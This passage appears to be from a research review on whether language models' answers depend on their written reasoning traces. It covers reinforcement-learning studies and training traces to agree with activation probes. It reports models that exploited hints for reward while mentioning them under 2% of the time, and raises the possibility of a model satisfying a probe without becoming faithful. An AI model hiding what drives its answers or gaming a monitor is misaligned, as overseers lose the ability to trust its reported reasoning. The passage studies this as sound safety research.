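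Scalena and colleagues mention that text with no effect on the answer could still adjust the model's confidence or help with later questions in a conversation.

### What happens as training continues

To find out whether reasoning training makes answers depend more on the trace, researchers have to repeat these tests during training. Young reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues found that outcome-based reinforcement learning made models somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, but the improvement soon leveled off. When models instead learned during training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints in their traces less than 2% of the time.

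Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence before and after reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B. They cut each trace at every token and calculated

dependence = average over all cuts of D(p_k, p_T)

where p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, p_T is its probability after the whole trace, and D is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. If the answer is equally probable at every cut, the score is zero.

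Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The researchers also checked whether another model could work out the answer from the trace alone, and this became harder on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

One explanation is that the model didn't need a trace for many of these tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained a second copy to answer directly, using the same problems and settings. On tasks where both measures had ended low, the copy that wrote traces was about 5 points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Training on traces therefore added competence only where the answer depended on the trace or the trace was clear enough for another model to use.

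But even when a model's answers don't depend on its written steps after training, better steps might still help with the task. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which dependence had ended near zero and first trained the model to imitate a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then repeated the reinforcement learning. With no examples, dependence ended at about 0.05 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 examples, dependence ended at about 0.4, and with more examples accuracy reached roughly 50–63%. Written steps could help with these tasks, but rewarding only the answers hadn't taught the model to write useful ones.

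In a further experiment, they kept the usual reward for right answers and added one for either dependence or traces that another model could follow. Either added reward tended to improve both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. Training can therefore make answers depend more on the written steps without making the model better at the task. It can also make answers depend less on them, as with the agents that responded less to substituted traces while their actions improved.

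### Training traces to match the activations

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to write traces that agree with what a probe finds in their activations. They used three tasks and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

One task used questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" The trace should include Justin Bieber as the intermediate step only if the probe also detects him in the activations. Another task added a misleading hint, which the trace should mention only if the hint influenced the model.

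The third task was two-digit multiplication. For 23 × 45, the model writes 115 and 920 and adds them to get 1035. If an experimenter changes 115 to 118 and the model then writes 1038, it used the written number. If it still writes 1035, it got the answer some other way. Hong and colleagues trained the probe to use the activations to tell these two cases apart.

In the simplest form of training, each model wrote several responses to every question. The researchers kept the responses in which the trace and the activations agreed, whether or not the answer was right, and trained the model to imitate them. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, with scores on a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

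| Task | Agreement: before and after | Accuracy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.448, 0.689 | 32.9%, 33.2% |
| Hints | 0.574, 0.652 | 74.9%, 74.6% |
| Multiplication | 0.759, 0.842 | 62.9%, 81.4% |

(For the hint task, the accuracies are for questions without a hint.)

On the first two tasks, agreement improved and accuracy hardly changed. Other training methods, which also rewarded right answers, gave broadly similar results for these tasks and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. This is good evidence that presentation can change separately from competence.

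On multiplication, training changed how the models calculated. Hong and colleagues altered the written partial products in cases where agreement had improved. This changed the outcome 29% of the time before training and 72% afterward. Equivalent interventions on facts and hints had about the same effect before and after training, so on those tasks the models had mainly changed what they reported.

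The gain in multiplication accuracy probably came from the kind of responses the researchers kept. Before training, in about 70% of Gemma's agreeing responses, the model used the partial products and the written sum was consistent. Imitating those responses would teach the model to add the partial products it had written, which is also a good way to get the right answer.

The probes were accurate in 83–91% of cases, so some of the apparent disagreement is measurement error. A model could in principle learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more faithful, but this is less likely because agreement also improved on most measures that the training hadn't used. Improvements in reporting on facts carried over to hints and vice versa, but neither carried over to multiplication. A long trace may involve recalling facts, responding to hints and calculating, and Hong and colleagues note that the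 training needed for one could conflict with that needed for another.
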